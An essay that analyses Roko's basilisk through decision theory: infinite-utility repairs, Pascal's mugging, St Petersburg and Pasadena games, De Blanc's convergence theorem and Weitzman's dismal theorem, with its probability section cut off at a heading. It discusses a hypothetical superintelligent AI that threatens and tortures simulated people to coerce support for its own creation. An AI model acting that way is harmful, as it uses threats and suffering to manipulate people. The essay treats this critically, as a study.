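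On the other side, Hájek and Roy Sorensen have argued that rationality doesn't require continuity. Chen and Rubio give the example of Theresa, who has credence 0.6 that Odin is the true god and 0.4 that Ra is. Each offers an infinitely valuable afterlife, and no amount of money could persuade her to switch to Ra, although she values every extra dollar as much as the last. Her preferences violate continuity, but they are easy to understand and consistent.

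Theresa's case suggests that the continuity axiom is too strong to require of everyone, so violating it isn't enough to refute the basilisk argument. But her case doesn't show that many people share her preferences. Someone who really regarded endless torture as infinitely worse than poverty would give up everything they own to lower its probability by one in a trillion. Hardly anyone lives like this, including people who say that nothing could be worse than hell. The argument's defenders also need a rule that can handle the preferences they are assuming.

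### Restoring the comparisons

Hájek sets two requirements for any repair of Pascal's wager. An infinite payoff must still outweigh every finite one, whatever the credence, and a smaller chance of the infinite payoff must count for less than a larger one. Standard arithmetic with infinity meets only the first requirement, but several proposals meet both, and all of them also work for infinite losses.

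The simplest rule comes from George Schlesinger, who suggested that when several options have infinite expected value, people should choose the one most likely to bring the infinite prize. For an infinite loss, this means choosing the option that makes the loss least likely and comparing finite payoffs only to break a tie. Suppose abstaining carries a one-in-a-trillion chance of endless punishment, and contributing halves it. Under this rule, a person should contribute, even if doing so costs all their disposable income and lowers the risk by only half a trillionth.

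The finite payoffs would hardly ever matter, because two options will rarely carry exactly the same risk. The household would have to choose its fire insurance according to which option made a basilisk very slightly less likely. Sorensen objected that the rule is ad hoc, since it lacks the kind of foundation that von Neumann and Morgenstern gave to expected value.

Bartha supplies one by measuring utility as a ratio. The relative utility of $A$ compared with $B$ needs a base point $Z$, which must be no better than either. When all the utilities are finite and $B$ is better than $Z$, it is

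$$U(A,B;Z) = \frac{u(A)-u(Z)}{u(B)-u(Z)}.$$

When the utilities aren't finite, Bartha defines the ratio through preferences between gambles, without using infinite numbers. $A$ is infinitely good compared with $B$ if the person would give up $B$ for a gamble that gives any chance of $A$, however small, and otherwise gives $Z$. This approach drops the continuity axiom and keeps the others.

In Pascal's wager, heaven has a relative utility of 1 when measured against itself, and everything else has 0. The basilisk matrix gives the opposite pattern. The base point has to be the punishment, because nothing is worse, and the best outcome is living under an AI that spares you. A person with these preferences would rather accept any finite outcome for certain than run any risk of the punishment to get the best one. Every finite outcome therefore has a relative utility of 1, and the punishment has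 0:

| Relative utility | AI is never built | AI is built |
|---|---|---|
| Aware, does not contribute | 1 | 0 |
| Aware, contributes | 1 | 1 |

The expected relative utility of an option is then 1 minus the probability of punishment. Maximising it gives the same result as Schlesinger's rule, but now axioms support it. The cost of contributing no longer appears in the table. Comparing the finite outcomes with one another, using a finite base point, would bring it back, but that comparison matters only between options with the same risk of punishment.

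Chen and Rubio keep ordinary utilities but express them in John Conway's surreal numbers, which include the real numbers along with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. One infinite number, $\omega$, is greater than every whole number but obeys normal arithmetic: $\omega/2$ is less than $\omega$, $\omega + 1$ is greater, and $\omega - \omega$ is 0. The coin with a 90% chance of heads is now worth $0.8\,\omega$, and the one with a 10% chance is worth $-0.8\,\omega$. Chen and Rubio also prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for these numbers. A weaker form of continuity still holds because probabilities can be infinitely small. If the punishment is $-\omega$, a $1/\omega$ chance of it is exactly as bad as losing one's disposable income.

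At a credence of 1 in 500, the original basilisk matrix gives these results:

| | Plain infinity | Probability of punishment | Expected relative utility | Surreal expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | −0.996 | 0 | 1 | −0.996 |
| Contribute with probability 0.999 | −∞ | 0.000002 | 0.999998 | −0.995004 − 0.000002 $\omega$ |
| Abstain | −∞ | 0.002 | 0.998 | −0.002 $\omega$ |

All three repairs now rank almost certain contribution well above abstaining. They also rank the options when contributing is risky. If contributing lowers the probability of punishment from $q$ to $q'$ at a cost of $c$, the surreal calculation recommends it when

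$$(q-q')(1+\omega) > c.$$

This is the condition that the split matrix gave for a finite loss, with $\omega$ in place of $L$. But the left-hand side is now infinite whenever $q - q'$ is a positive real number. A reduction of one in a trillion therefore justifies any finite sacrifice, and so does a reduction of one in $10^{30}$.

The repairs therefore answer the objection that all the options in the basilisk argument tie, but they also restore the result that made people suspicious of the argument, as Hájek's first requirement would lead us to expect. A defender now has to show that contributing makes punishment less likely overall, whereas with plain infinity it was enough that a punishing AI was possible. On Roko's premises, each donation also makes the AI more likely to exist, so someone who thinks contributors would be only slightly safer might find that donating raises their risk. Under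 the repaired calculation, they should then keep their money, however large the finite benefit of giving.

Hájek doubts that the repairs save Pascal's wager. Pascal thought of salvation as the best thing possible, but a salvation worth $\omega$ is worse than one worth $\omega + 1$ and insignificant next to one worth $\omega^2$. Chen and Rubio reply that the existence of a bigger number does not imply that anything better exists for it to represent. This dispute does not affect the basilisk argument, which does not assume that the punishment is the worst thing possible.

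The larger infinities create another problem, however, because a person who accepts one infinite threat can find it outweighed by a far less likely one. In one of Chen and Rubio's examples, a god assigned a credence of 0.1 outweighs one assigned a credence of 0.5, because the first offers a higher order of infinity. Similarly, a one in a trillion chance of losing $\omega^2$ outweighs a 1 in 500 chance of losing $\omega$.

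### Credences that cancel an infinite loss

If no change to the utilities stops a tiny probability from dominating the expected value, one might change the probability instead. A credence of exactly 0 would remove the problem, and abstaining would then be better than contributing by the cost of contributing.

Assigning a credence of 0 requires a kind of certainty that few people can defend. Hájek discusses the principle of regularity, which allows a credence of 0 only for contradictions, and a machine that punishes people is not a contradiction. Someone with a credence of 0 should also be willing to accept, for no payment, a bet in which they lose their house if the basilisk ever appears.

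Regularity has exceptions. As Hájek and Jackson note, the standard theory gives probability 0 to a radium atom's decaying at exactly noon, even though it could. The probability is 0 because noon is one instant among infinitely many, whereas "someone builds an AI that punishes people" is a much broader description. Probability 0 is more plausible for punishment that literally never ends, since that would presumably require an endless supply of energy. Even then, assigning 0 would require complete certainty that present-day physics is right about this.

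An infinitely small credence is less extreme. If the loss is $\omega$ and the credence in it is $1/\omega$, the expected loss is 1 and the decision is an ordinary one. In the split matrix, contributing at a cost of 2 would not be worthwhile. One argument for such credences is that there are infinitely many rival hypotheses and no reason to favour any of them. However, the credence has to be small enough to offset the loss. A credence of $1/\omega$ in a loss of $\omega^2$ still gives an infinite expected loss.

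A further difficulty is that no finite amount of evidence can raise an infinitely small credence to an ordinary one. By Bayes' rule, a discovery that is a million times more likely if the basilisk is real would raise a credence of $1/\omega$ only to about a million divided by $\omega$. The expected loss would rise to about a million, so the person might start contributing, but they would still bet their house against a cent that the AI will never appear. Nor can any finite amount of contrary evidence lower a credence of 1 in 500 to an infinitely small one, so anyone who has an infinitely small credence must have started with one.

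Perhaps nobody has an exact credence in something like the basilisk. If a person's credence is spread over a range, say from 0 to 1 in 500, then abstaining is better at 0 and infinitely worse at every other credence in the range. Hájek has argued that Pascal's wager fails for people whose range includes 0, because wagering is then best at only some of the credences in their range. The same reasoning would permit such a person to abstain from helping the basilisk.

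This way out depends heavily on the lower end of the range. If the range starts at one in a trillion instead of 0, contributing is better at every credence in the range, at least if it guarantees safety. Susanna Rinard has objected that if regularity rules out a credence of 0, it should also rule out a range that includes 0. Updating doesn't remove the problem, because a lower end of 0 stays at 0 whatever the person learns. They would still be free to abstain after seeing strong evidence that the AI was being built.

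The decision rule also matters. A cautious person might judge each option by the credence in their range that is least favourable to it. In the original matrix, contributing would then be worth −1 and abstaining minus infinity, so they would contribute even though their range includes 0.

Finally, someone might assign no probability to the basilisk, not even a range, because they think there is too little evidence for one. Hájek and Jackson accept that a missing probability would block Pascal's calculation. But abstaining would then have no expected value either, so the person would need some other reason to keep their money.

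## When losses are finite but have no limit

Expected-value reasoning can fail even when every possible loss is finite, in much the same way as it does with infinite losses, if there is no worst outcome. Whether it does depends on whether probabilities fall faster than losses grow.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an enormous number of people if the victim refuses. The number is finite but too large for ordinary notation, so Yudkowsky wrote it as $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ using Knuth's up-arrows, where each extra arrow stands for repeating the previous operation. With one arrow, $3\uparrow 3$ is 27. With two, $3\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is $3^{27}$, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is a tower of exponents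 about 7.6 trillion threes high.

The improbability of the mugger's story may not offset the number of victims, because a number can be enormous and still be easy to describe. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for setting priors, favours hypotheses that a short computer program can generate, and roughly halves the prior for each extra bit of program. Magic powers might need a very long program, but adding another arrow to the notation for the number of victims takes only a few more bits. Yudkowsky suggested a probability written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the length of the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying the mugger's number by this fraction leaves it practically unchanged.

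Even $3\uparrow\uparrow 4$, a far smaller number, has about 3.6 trillion digits. The Bible has roughly three million letters, so multiplying by Yudkowsky's fraction removes about three million of those digits and leaves more than 99.9999% of them.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with more manageable numbers. An unarmed mugger offers Blaise Pascal a deal. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance ($10^{-16}$) that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise, however generous. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for the contents of his wallet, which are worth one happy day to him. The promise has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. The mugger assures him that the offer doesn't involve any infinite values.

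The same calculation applies if the mugger instead threatens 1,000 quadrillion days of misery, each as bad as a happy day is good. At Pascal's credence, refusing has an expected value of −100, while paying has an expected value of −1 if it guarantees safety. Paying would have the higher expected value for any threat of more than 10 quadrillion days.

If Pascal makes a mistake, it is early in the conversation, when he agrees to assign the same credence to every promise the mugger might make. Before that, he is more sceptical of bigger promises. He gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will return ten times the wallet's value, and a much lower chance of 2,000 times. Once his credence no longer falls as the promises grow, the mugger can make handing over the wallet look worthwhile by naming a large enough number.

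According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, someone who turns down a small offer will also turn down a large one if their credence in the offer falls at least as fast as the payoff grows. Pascal could therefore have kept refusing the mugger by lowering his credence as the offers grew.

It is a separate question, about priors, whether anyone has good reason to lower their credence this quickly. Another question is whether a different mugger might punish people for paying. Yudkowsky thought the possibility of rival gods answered Pascal's original wager fairly easily, because infinities are all the same size and can be treated as canceling. Huge finite amounts cancel only if their probabilities match exactly, and any slight mismatch would dominate the decision. Yudkowsky said he would not pay the mugger and would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality. He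 worried that an AI built to follow the calculation would have no such doubts.

### The St Petersburg game, played for losses

Even if a person's credence in a threat falls in proportion to its size, their total expected loss can still be infinite, because they have to add up the expected losses from all possible threats. The St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century gambling puzzle, shows how infinitely many small expected values can have an infinite sum.

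In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss $n$, the player wins $2^n$. To turn the game into losses, suppose the player loses $2^n$ instead. Half the time they lose 2, a quarter of the time they lose 4, and so on. The expected value is

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^n}\cdot 2^n = -(1+1+1+\cdots) = -\infty.$$

The chance of losing more than 1,000 is only 1 in 512, and the chance of losing more than a million is 1 in 524,288. The coin will almost certainly land heads eventually, so the player will lose a finite amount. Yet someone who maximises expected value should pay any finite sum to avoid playing once.

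Each possible loss adds just 1 to the expected loss, so no single outcome looks alarming. The total is infinite because there are infinitely many of them. If the loss grew a little more slowly from one toss to the next, the total would be finite:

| Each extra toss multiplies the loss by | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.9 | 19 |
| 1.99 | 199 |
| 2 or more | infinite |

A player would hardly notice the difference between the last two rows. If the first heads comes on the tenth toss, they lose 974 with a factor of 1.99 and 1,024 with a factor of 2.

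A cap on the loss keeps the expected loss in the St Petersburg game small. If nobody can lose more than $2^{30}$, or about a billion, the expected loss is 31, and doubling the cap adds only 1. Other distributions are much more sensitive to the cap. Suppose the chance of losing more than $L$ is $1/\sqrt{L}$, for any $L$ above 1. With a cap of a trillion, the expected loss is about 2 million, and raising the cap a hundredfold makes it ten times larger. Someone who is sure that there is a cap, but has no idea how high it is, would know that the expected loss is finite but not even roughly how large it is.

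The St Petersburg distribution has the same effect on the basilisk matrix as an infinite punishment. In the split version, contributing is better when $q(1+L) > c$, and if the size of the punishment is uncertain, its expected value replaces $L$. Suppose the AI would set each victim's sentence by tossing a coin, with $2^n$ days of torture if the first heads comes on toss $n$. The expected sentence would be infinite, so contributing would be better at any credence above zero, provided it guaranteed safety, even though nobody would be tortured forever. If contributors still risked the same sentence, both options would again be worth minus infinity.

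### Why diminishing marginal utility does not help

In 1738, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed a solution to the original game, which was to look at the expected utility of the winnings instead of the expected amount. If utility is the natural logarithm of the winnings, the game is worth

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\ln 2^n = 2\ln 2 = \ln 4,$$

which is the utility of winning 4 for certain.

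The same assumption has the opposite effect on losses. If each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before, each further unit lost hurts more than the last. For the household in the insurance example, which has 250,000 and logarithmic utility, gaining 200,000 is about 1.7 times as good as gaining 100,000, but losing 200,000 is about 3.2 times as bad as losing 100,000.

In a St Petersburg game played for losses, this household would be ruined if the first 17 tosses all landed tails, which has a probability of 1 in 131,072. Bernoulli's remedy, logarithmic utility, makes large gains less attractive but large losses even worse. Logarithmic utility falls to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero, so the household would give up almost everything it owns to avoid that risk.

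To make the game's expected loss finite, the utility curve would have to bend the other way, so that each extra day of suffering matters less than the one before. Suppose $L$ days of suffering are as bad as $\sqrt{L}$ units. The expected loss from the game is only about 2.4 units. However, someone with this utility curve would prefer a coin toss between 200 days of suffering and none to 100 days for certain, which few people would consider the cautious choice.

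It also works only for this particular game. If the losses grow as $4^n$ instead of $2^n$, their square roots are $2^n$ and the expected loss is infinite again. The mathematician Karl Menger argued in 1934 that, however slowly utility grows, a game of gains with large enough prizes has infinite expected utility unless utility has an upper limit. Similarly, only a lower limit on utility keeps the expected loss finite in every game of losses. Such a limit has drawbacks as a general rule for making decisions.

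### De Blanc's theorem

In the St Petersburg game, expected utility fails to converge because of stipulated probabilities, but the same problem can arise without them. Peter de Blanc, a mathematician who had discussed the mugging with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that if utility is unbounded, expected utility never converges under one influential kind of prior.

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered a single observation. An unknown rule turns inputs into outputs, and someone who has seen a few of its outputs wants to know the expected utility of trying a new input. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to someone who keeps acting and observing. The later version makes four assumptions:

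1. The person gives positive credence to every computable environment, meaning every rule that a program could use to decide what they will observe next, given what they have done so far.
2. There is a computable lower limit on these credences. Given any program, one can calculate a positive number that the credence in the corresponding environment never falls below. For example, someone could list all programs and halve the limit at each step down the list.
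3. Utility depends only on what the person perceives.
4. Utility is "computably unbounded from below". For any loss, a program can find a finite series of perceptions that guarantees a loss at least that large, whatever happens afterwards.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either minus infinity or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded above, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

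The proof relies on short programs being able to produce very large numbers. Let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs produces before stopping. No computable function can stay above $B$ forever. If one did, somebody could write a program that worked out its own position in the list, calculated the function's value there, and produced a larger number, contradicting the assumption that the function was above $B$.

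De Blanc then uses each of these programs to build an environment that agrees with everything the person has observed so far and afterwards causes them a loss at least as large as the number the program produces. The construction is mechanical, so the lower limit on the credence in each environment is a computable function of the program's position in the list. But $B$ grows faster than any computable function, so for infinitely many of these environments, the loss is larger than 1 divided by the credence. Each of them contributes at least 1 to the expected loss, so the sum cannot be finite.

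Collecting more evidence does not help, because De Blanc's environments fit all the observations so far perfectly, so Bayes' rule never lowers the credence in them. After any amount of ordinary experience, there are still infinitely many hypotheses under which disaster starts tomorrow.

The fourth assumption is stronger than it looks. If someone thinks that later happiness could always make up for earlier suffering, no finite period of torture guarantees a large overall loss, and the 2009 theorem does not apply. The theorem does apply to someone who thinks that n days of torture guarantee an overall loss of at least n units, whatever happens afterwards.

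The second assumption is more controversial. In a LessWrong discussion, *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, one participant called the result an artefact of having to calculate a probability for each hypothesis without knowing whether it is meaningful. The complaint has some merit, since a person could avoid the theorem by checking how much harm each hypothesis predicts and lowering their credence to match. But to check, they might have to run a program that never stops, and no general method can identify such programs in advance. A sufficiently cautious prior exists mathematically, but no program can calculate even a lower limit for it that meets De Blanc's condition.

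De Blanc suggests several other ways to avoid the problem. People could care about the world instead of their perceptions of it, for example by wanting their family to be safe and not just to seem safe. The theorem would then not apply, although expected utility might still fail to converge. People could also consider fewer hypotheses or have an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc thinks the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function.

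Nobody assigns credences to every possible program, so the theorem does not prove that anyone's decisions have undefined expected values. But it is a serious problem for defenders of the basilisk argument who say that rational people must take every possible threat into account. Someone who does so must include infinitely many hypotheses besides the basilisk. The expected values of contributing and abstaining are then both minus infinity or undefined, so the calculation gives no reason to contribute.

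### Gains and losses with no total

If only losses are unlimited, the expected value can be minus infinity, which at least makes a gamble worse than any certain outcome. When gains are unlimited too, there may be no expected value of any kind. The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek showed this in 2004 with the Pasadena game. Someone again tosses a coin until it lands heads, but now the player wins if this takes an odd number of tosses and loses if it takes an even number:

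| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| $n$ | $1/2^n$ | $(-1)^{n-1}\,2^n/n$ | $(-1)^{n-1}/n$ |

Added in this order, the last column comes to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. But if one takes a single gain followed by two losses each time, the same numbers come to half as much:

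$$1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac14 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac16 - \tfrac18 + \cdots = \tfrac12\ln 2 \approx 0.35.$$

Adding the Pasadena game's probability-weighted payoffs in a different order can give any total, including a negative one, because the gains alone add up to plus infinity and the losses alone to minus infinity. An expected value is supposed to depend only on the payoffs and their probabilities, not on their order, so the game doesn't have one.

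In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) sets the mugging in a pub. Instead of claiming magic powers, the mugger asks for a pint and appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, goes further and argues that the value of the future actually resembles the Pasadena game. The argument applies to people who count lives equally whenever they occur, add up the value of all those lives, and choose whatever has the highest expected total.

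Wilkinson first considers the possibility that someone will one day play a Pasadena game. Any nonzero probability of this would leave the future as a whole without an expected value. But perhaps people know that nobody ever will. It may be reasonable to rule out one very peculiar distribution over outcomes, even if it is overconfident to rule out any particular outcome. Wilkinson therefore relies mainly on a model of how civilisation might spread.

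In the model, people settle in clusters that are far apart. The universe's accelerating expansion eventually separates them so completely that a disaster in one can't affect another. Each cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as great a chance of founding a new one. As the number of clusters grows, they become less likely to all die out. The total value of the future depends on the clusters' combined lifespan and on whether life in them is good or bad.

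To approximate this model, Wilkinson uses a distribution called the Aquila game, whose probability density is

$$p(v) = \frac{a}{b + |v|^{3/2}},$$

where $v$ is the total value and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. The chance that the total is worse than $-L$ therefore falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, which is slower than in the St Petersburg game. The same is true of very good totals. The distribution is symmetric around zero, so it is tempting to say that its expected value is zero. But the positive half is infinite and so is the negative half, and infinity minus infinity has no value.

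The expected value stays undefined even if good futures are more likely than bad ones, because its positive and negative parts are both still infinite. Wilkinson argues that it also stays undefined even though civilisation may be unable to grow forever, because we don't know that growth must end, and mixing the Aquila game with more modest forecasts leaves the total undefined as long as the game has some probability. The same reasoning applies to disasters that could destroy every cluster at once, since they might be physically impossible.

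Expected-value reasoning could not rank saving a child's life above doing nothing, or even rank two breakfast cereals as equally good when they have exactly the same effects on the future. Wilkinson takes these bizarre consequences as a reason to strengthen expected-value theory, and argues that a suitable extension can compare such options while remaining risk-neutral.

Another solution is a utility curve that flattens in both directions, so that enormous gains and losses both count for less. For the Aquila game, taking the fourth root of the size of each gain or loss is enough to make the expected utility finite. For losses, though, this involves the same strange attitude to risk that made the expected utility of the St Petersburg game finite.

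The weakest part of Wilkinson's argument is the positive credence in growth without any limit. Someone certain of a limit would get a defined expected value, but it could be extremely sensitive to where the limit was. With tails like those of the Aquila game, a limit a hundred times higher makes the expected gains and the expected losses each about ten times larger. If good futures are even slightly more likely than bad ones, the net expected value also becomes about ten times larger.

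### The dismal theorem

Climate economists have met the same problem with a much more ordinary harm, a fall in consumption. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman derived it from assumptions that economists use routinely, and he called his result the dismal theorem.

Let $C$ be average consumption roughly two centuries from now, after subtracting the damage from climate change, with today's consumption equal to 1. A common choice for its utility is

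$$U(C) = \frac{C^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta},$$

where $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value. Utility is then $-1/C$, which is −1 at today's level of consumption, −10 at a tenth of it and −1,000 at a thousandth. It falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Suppose that the growth in consumption, $Y = \ln C$, has a normal distribution with a known mean $\mu$ and a known standard deviation $s$. For $\eta = 2$, expected utility is finite:

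$$E[U] = -E[e^{-Y}] = -\exp\!\left(-\mu + \tfrac12 s^2\right).$$

In reality, nobody knows $s$, so people have to estimate it from limited data. Suppose they have $n$ observations and start with a prior for $s$ proportional to $s^{-k}$. Weitzman chose this form because it does not depend on the units of measurement. Bayes' rule gives a range of credible values for $s$, and averaging the normal distributions over that range gives the predictive distribution

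$$f(y) \propto \left(1+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{n\,v}\right)^{-(n+k)/2},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the observations. This is a Student-t distribution with $n+k-1$ degrees of freedom (Weitzman says $n+k$, but the difference does not affect the result).

Near the centre, the Student-t distribution looks almost exactly like a normal distribution, but the small chance that $s$ is large makes its tails much heavier. Ten standard units from the centre, a Student-t density with 10 degrees of freedom is about $10^{16}$ times as high as a normal density.

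Far below the mean, the density falls roughly as $|y|^{-(n+k)}$. But the harm grows exponentially, since $1/C = e^{-y}$. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected loss is infinite:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\mu} e^{-y} f(y)\,dy = \infty.$$

Weitzman's own theorem is about expected marginal utility, which determines how much consumption people would give up today for one extra guaranteed unit in the future. This expectation becomes infinite for the same reason.

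More data makes the dangerous tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it. If $n+k$ is 10 and past growth had a standard deviation of 0.1, the product of harm and probability shrinks until consumption falls to about 1/22,000 of today's, then grows. If $n+k$ is 100, this turning point is at about $4\times10^{-44}$ of today's consumption, which is far less than one atom of food per person. The expected loss is infinite in both cases, but with plenty of data the infinity comes entirely from outcomes that make no physical sense.

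Weitzman didn't think society should really pay an infinite price. To get a finite answer, he set a minimum level of consumption $D$, below which people die and cannot lose anything more. He tied it to a number $\lambda$, based on how much consumption people would trade for a lower risk of death. If $\lambda$ is 100, they would need about 1% more consumption to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying. With $\eta = 2$,

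$$D = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

Weitzman thought that 100 was a reasonable estimate for an individual life, but that the figure for civilisation, or for all life on Earth, was presumably much higher. The choice matters a great deal. In one of his examples, $\lambda$ is 1,000 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. Society should then be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. The same calculation with other values gives:

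| Value placed on survival, $\lambda$ | Minimum consumption, $D$ | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1/100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | about 1/1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | about 1/10,000 | 98% |

The cap removes the infinity, but the answer then depends largely on where the cap is set. Weitzman argued that other fixes, such as cutting off the tail of the distribution, would have the same problem. He also proved that expected marginal utility rises without limit as $\lambda$ grows, however much data there is.

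Weitzman did not conclude that every conceivable catastrophe deserves unlimited spending. He listed other possible disasters, including asteroids, pandemics and "runaway computer systems", but thought climate change was more worrying. Astronomers know a good deal about how often large asteroids hit the Earth, whereas nobody has seen what happens when greenhouse gases rise this quickly. He made what he called "unbelievably crude" estimates of a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, based on studies in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and an allowance for further feedbacks.

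### Arguments about the cap

The economist William Nordhaus, who had built some of the best-known models of climate policy, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under very special conditions. He developed this argument in a later draft.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows that a fat tail does not by itself make expected utility infinite. Suppose the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to $C^m$, so that a smaller $m$ means a fatter tail. Expected utility is then finite whenever $m + 2 > \eta$. If $\eta = 2.5$, for example, it is finite for any $m$ above 0.5. Weitzman gets an infinite result partly because he puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-zero consumption much more likely than a similar tail on consumption itself would.

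Nordhaus also finds the utility function implausible. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should spend 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. But real societies tolerate tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

Robert Pindyck, another economist, made a similar objection in 2011. He argued that it makes little sense for marginal utility to rise without limit, and that if it has a ceiling, expected marginal utility is finite however fat the tail is. Depending on the ceiling, a thin-tailed distribution can justify spending more than a fat-tailed one, because it may put more probability on severe but not extreme losses.

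Other utility functions limit the loss without a sudden cut-off. For instance, adding 0.01 to consumption before applying the formula with $\eta = 2$ gives a utility of −100 at zero consumption instead of minus infinity, so expected utility is finite for any distribution of consumption. In a broader family of similar functions, policy choices can be fairly insensitive to the extreme tail for plausible settings. This is a strong reply to the claim that fat tails must dominate every calculation, although someone still has to decide how bad zero consumption is.

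Nordhaus has another objection that does not depend on the utility function. The dismal theorem shows that the future has an infinitely bad expected value, but it does not include any policies, and people need to know how much a particular action would improve that value. If nobody can stop the very worst asteroids, those asteroids should not affect how much society spends on asteroid defence, however much harm they would do.

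Nordhaus also argued that evidence from the Earth's past climate sets a fairly high but secure upper limit on how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases, and that historical collapses in consumption don't have a fat enough tail to trigger the theorem. Weitzman had anticipated the first argument. He wrote that even if the temperature had a limit, economists would know very little about the damage at high temperatures, so the possible loss of welfare would still be practically unlimited. As for the second, the historical record is weaker evidence about catastrophes worse than any it contains, which are the ones Weitzman was worried about.

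Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that the practical implications were roughly similar under any of the formal versions. Weitzman (2011) likewise described himself as "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the way he had formalised them. This is a reasonable defence of taking catastrophes seriously, but it gives up much of what made the theorem striking. Without an infinite loss, the size and probability of the worst outcomes matter again, and people can disagree about both.

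The critics' best reply is that losses are capped, because consumption cannot fall below zero and death ends any further loss. That reply is harder to use against the basilisk argument. A simulated person could in principle suffer for much longer than a human lifetime, so death does not cap the loss.

Uncertainty about how long the punishment would last can therefore greatly increase the expected loss. Suppose each day of torture counts as 1 unit, the median punishment is 100 days, and the natural logarithm of its length is normally distributed. The expected punishment is about 9,000 days if the standard deviation is 3, and about 27 million days if it is 5. If the credence is one in a million, and contributing means losing 1 unit but guarantees safety, then abstaining is better in the first case and contributing is better in the second. If people had to estimate the standard deviation as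 in Weitzman's model, the expected punishment would be infinite. Weitzman could at least start from past growth rates, but nobody has observed a punishment of this kind.

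## Assigning probabilities to scenarios nobody has observed

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because they have counted many fires. Nobody has seen an AI punish people for failing to help build it, so a credence in the basilisk has to come from reasoning alone. Different ways of reasoning can give answers that differ by many orders of magnitude. The most important number is $q$, the credence that someone builds such an AI and that it punishes those who knew and did not help. If contributing lowers the payoff by 1 unit and guarantees safety, it is the better option when the loss from punishment exceeds $1/q - 1$.

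### Multiplying the conditions

One approach is to break the scenario into separate claims that would all have to be true. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* lists about a dozen. For instance, a human being would have to be able to predict how a superintelligence behaves, which the article compares to an ant modelling a human. The AI would also need to have no better use for its resources than torturing a simulation it had made itself. A shorter list might look like this:

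1. People build a superintelligent AI that means well, of roughly the kind Roko had in mind.
2. It reasons in a way that gives it a motive to carry out threats aimed at people in its past.
3. It acts on that motive instead of finding a kinder policy or a better use for its resources.
4. It can find out who knew about it and how much they gave.
5. It can recreate those people closely from whatever records survive.
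6. What happens to a copy matters as much to the original person as their own suffering would.

The credence in all six together is

$$q = P(C_1)\,P(C_2\mid C_1)\,P(C_3\mid C_1,C_2)\cdots P(C_6\mid C_1,\ldots,C_5).$$

If each condition has a probability of 10% given the earlier ones, $q$ is 1 in a million.

The probability of each condition should be estimated assuming the earlier ones hold. An AI that has already decided to punish people would presumably try hard to find out who they were, so the fourth condition might have a probability of 90% at that point, even if it would be only 10% for a superintelligence in general. That change alone raises $q$ to 9 in a million.

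The 10% figures are only illustrative, and $q$ is very sensitive to them. It is about 1 in 1,400 if each figure is 30%, and about 1 in 1.4 billion if each is 3%. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten on every condition will differ by a factor of a million on $q$.

A list can also make a scenario look less likely than it is by leaving out other routes to the same outcome. The fifth and sixth conditions are unnecessary if the AI arrives while its victims are still alive. If there is a 20% chance of that, given the first four conditions, the total credence is $0.2\times10^{-4} + 0.8\times10^{-6}$, or about 1 in 48,000.

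RationalWiki warns that chaining conditions together makes a story more convincing but less probable. This is useful because a story can never be more probable than its least probable part. But the article goes too far when it adds that more convincing stories are less likely, since some details are convincing because there is good evidence for them.

None of this helps against a large enough loss. At 1 in a million, contributing is better if $L$ exceeds 999,999. Six more conditions at 10% each would lower $q$ to one in a trillion and raise the threshold to about a trillion. If a day of torture is as bad as giving up all one's disposable income, a punishment lasting a billion years would then be too short to justify contributing, but three billion years would be enough. Each additional 10% condition multiplies the threshold by about ten, and anyone retelling the story can offset that by making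 the punishment ten times longer.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

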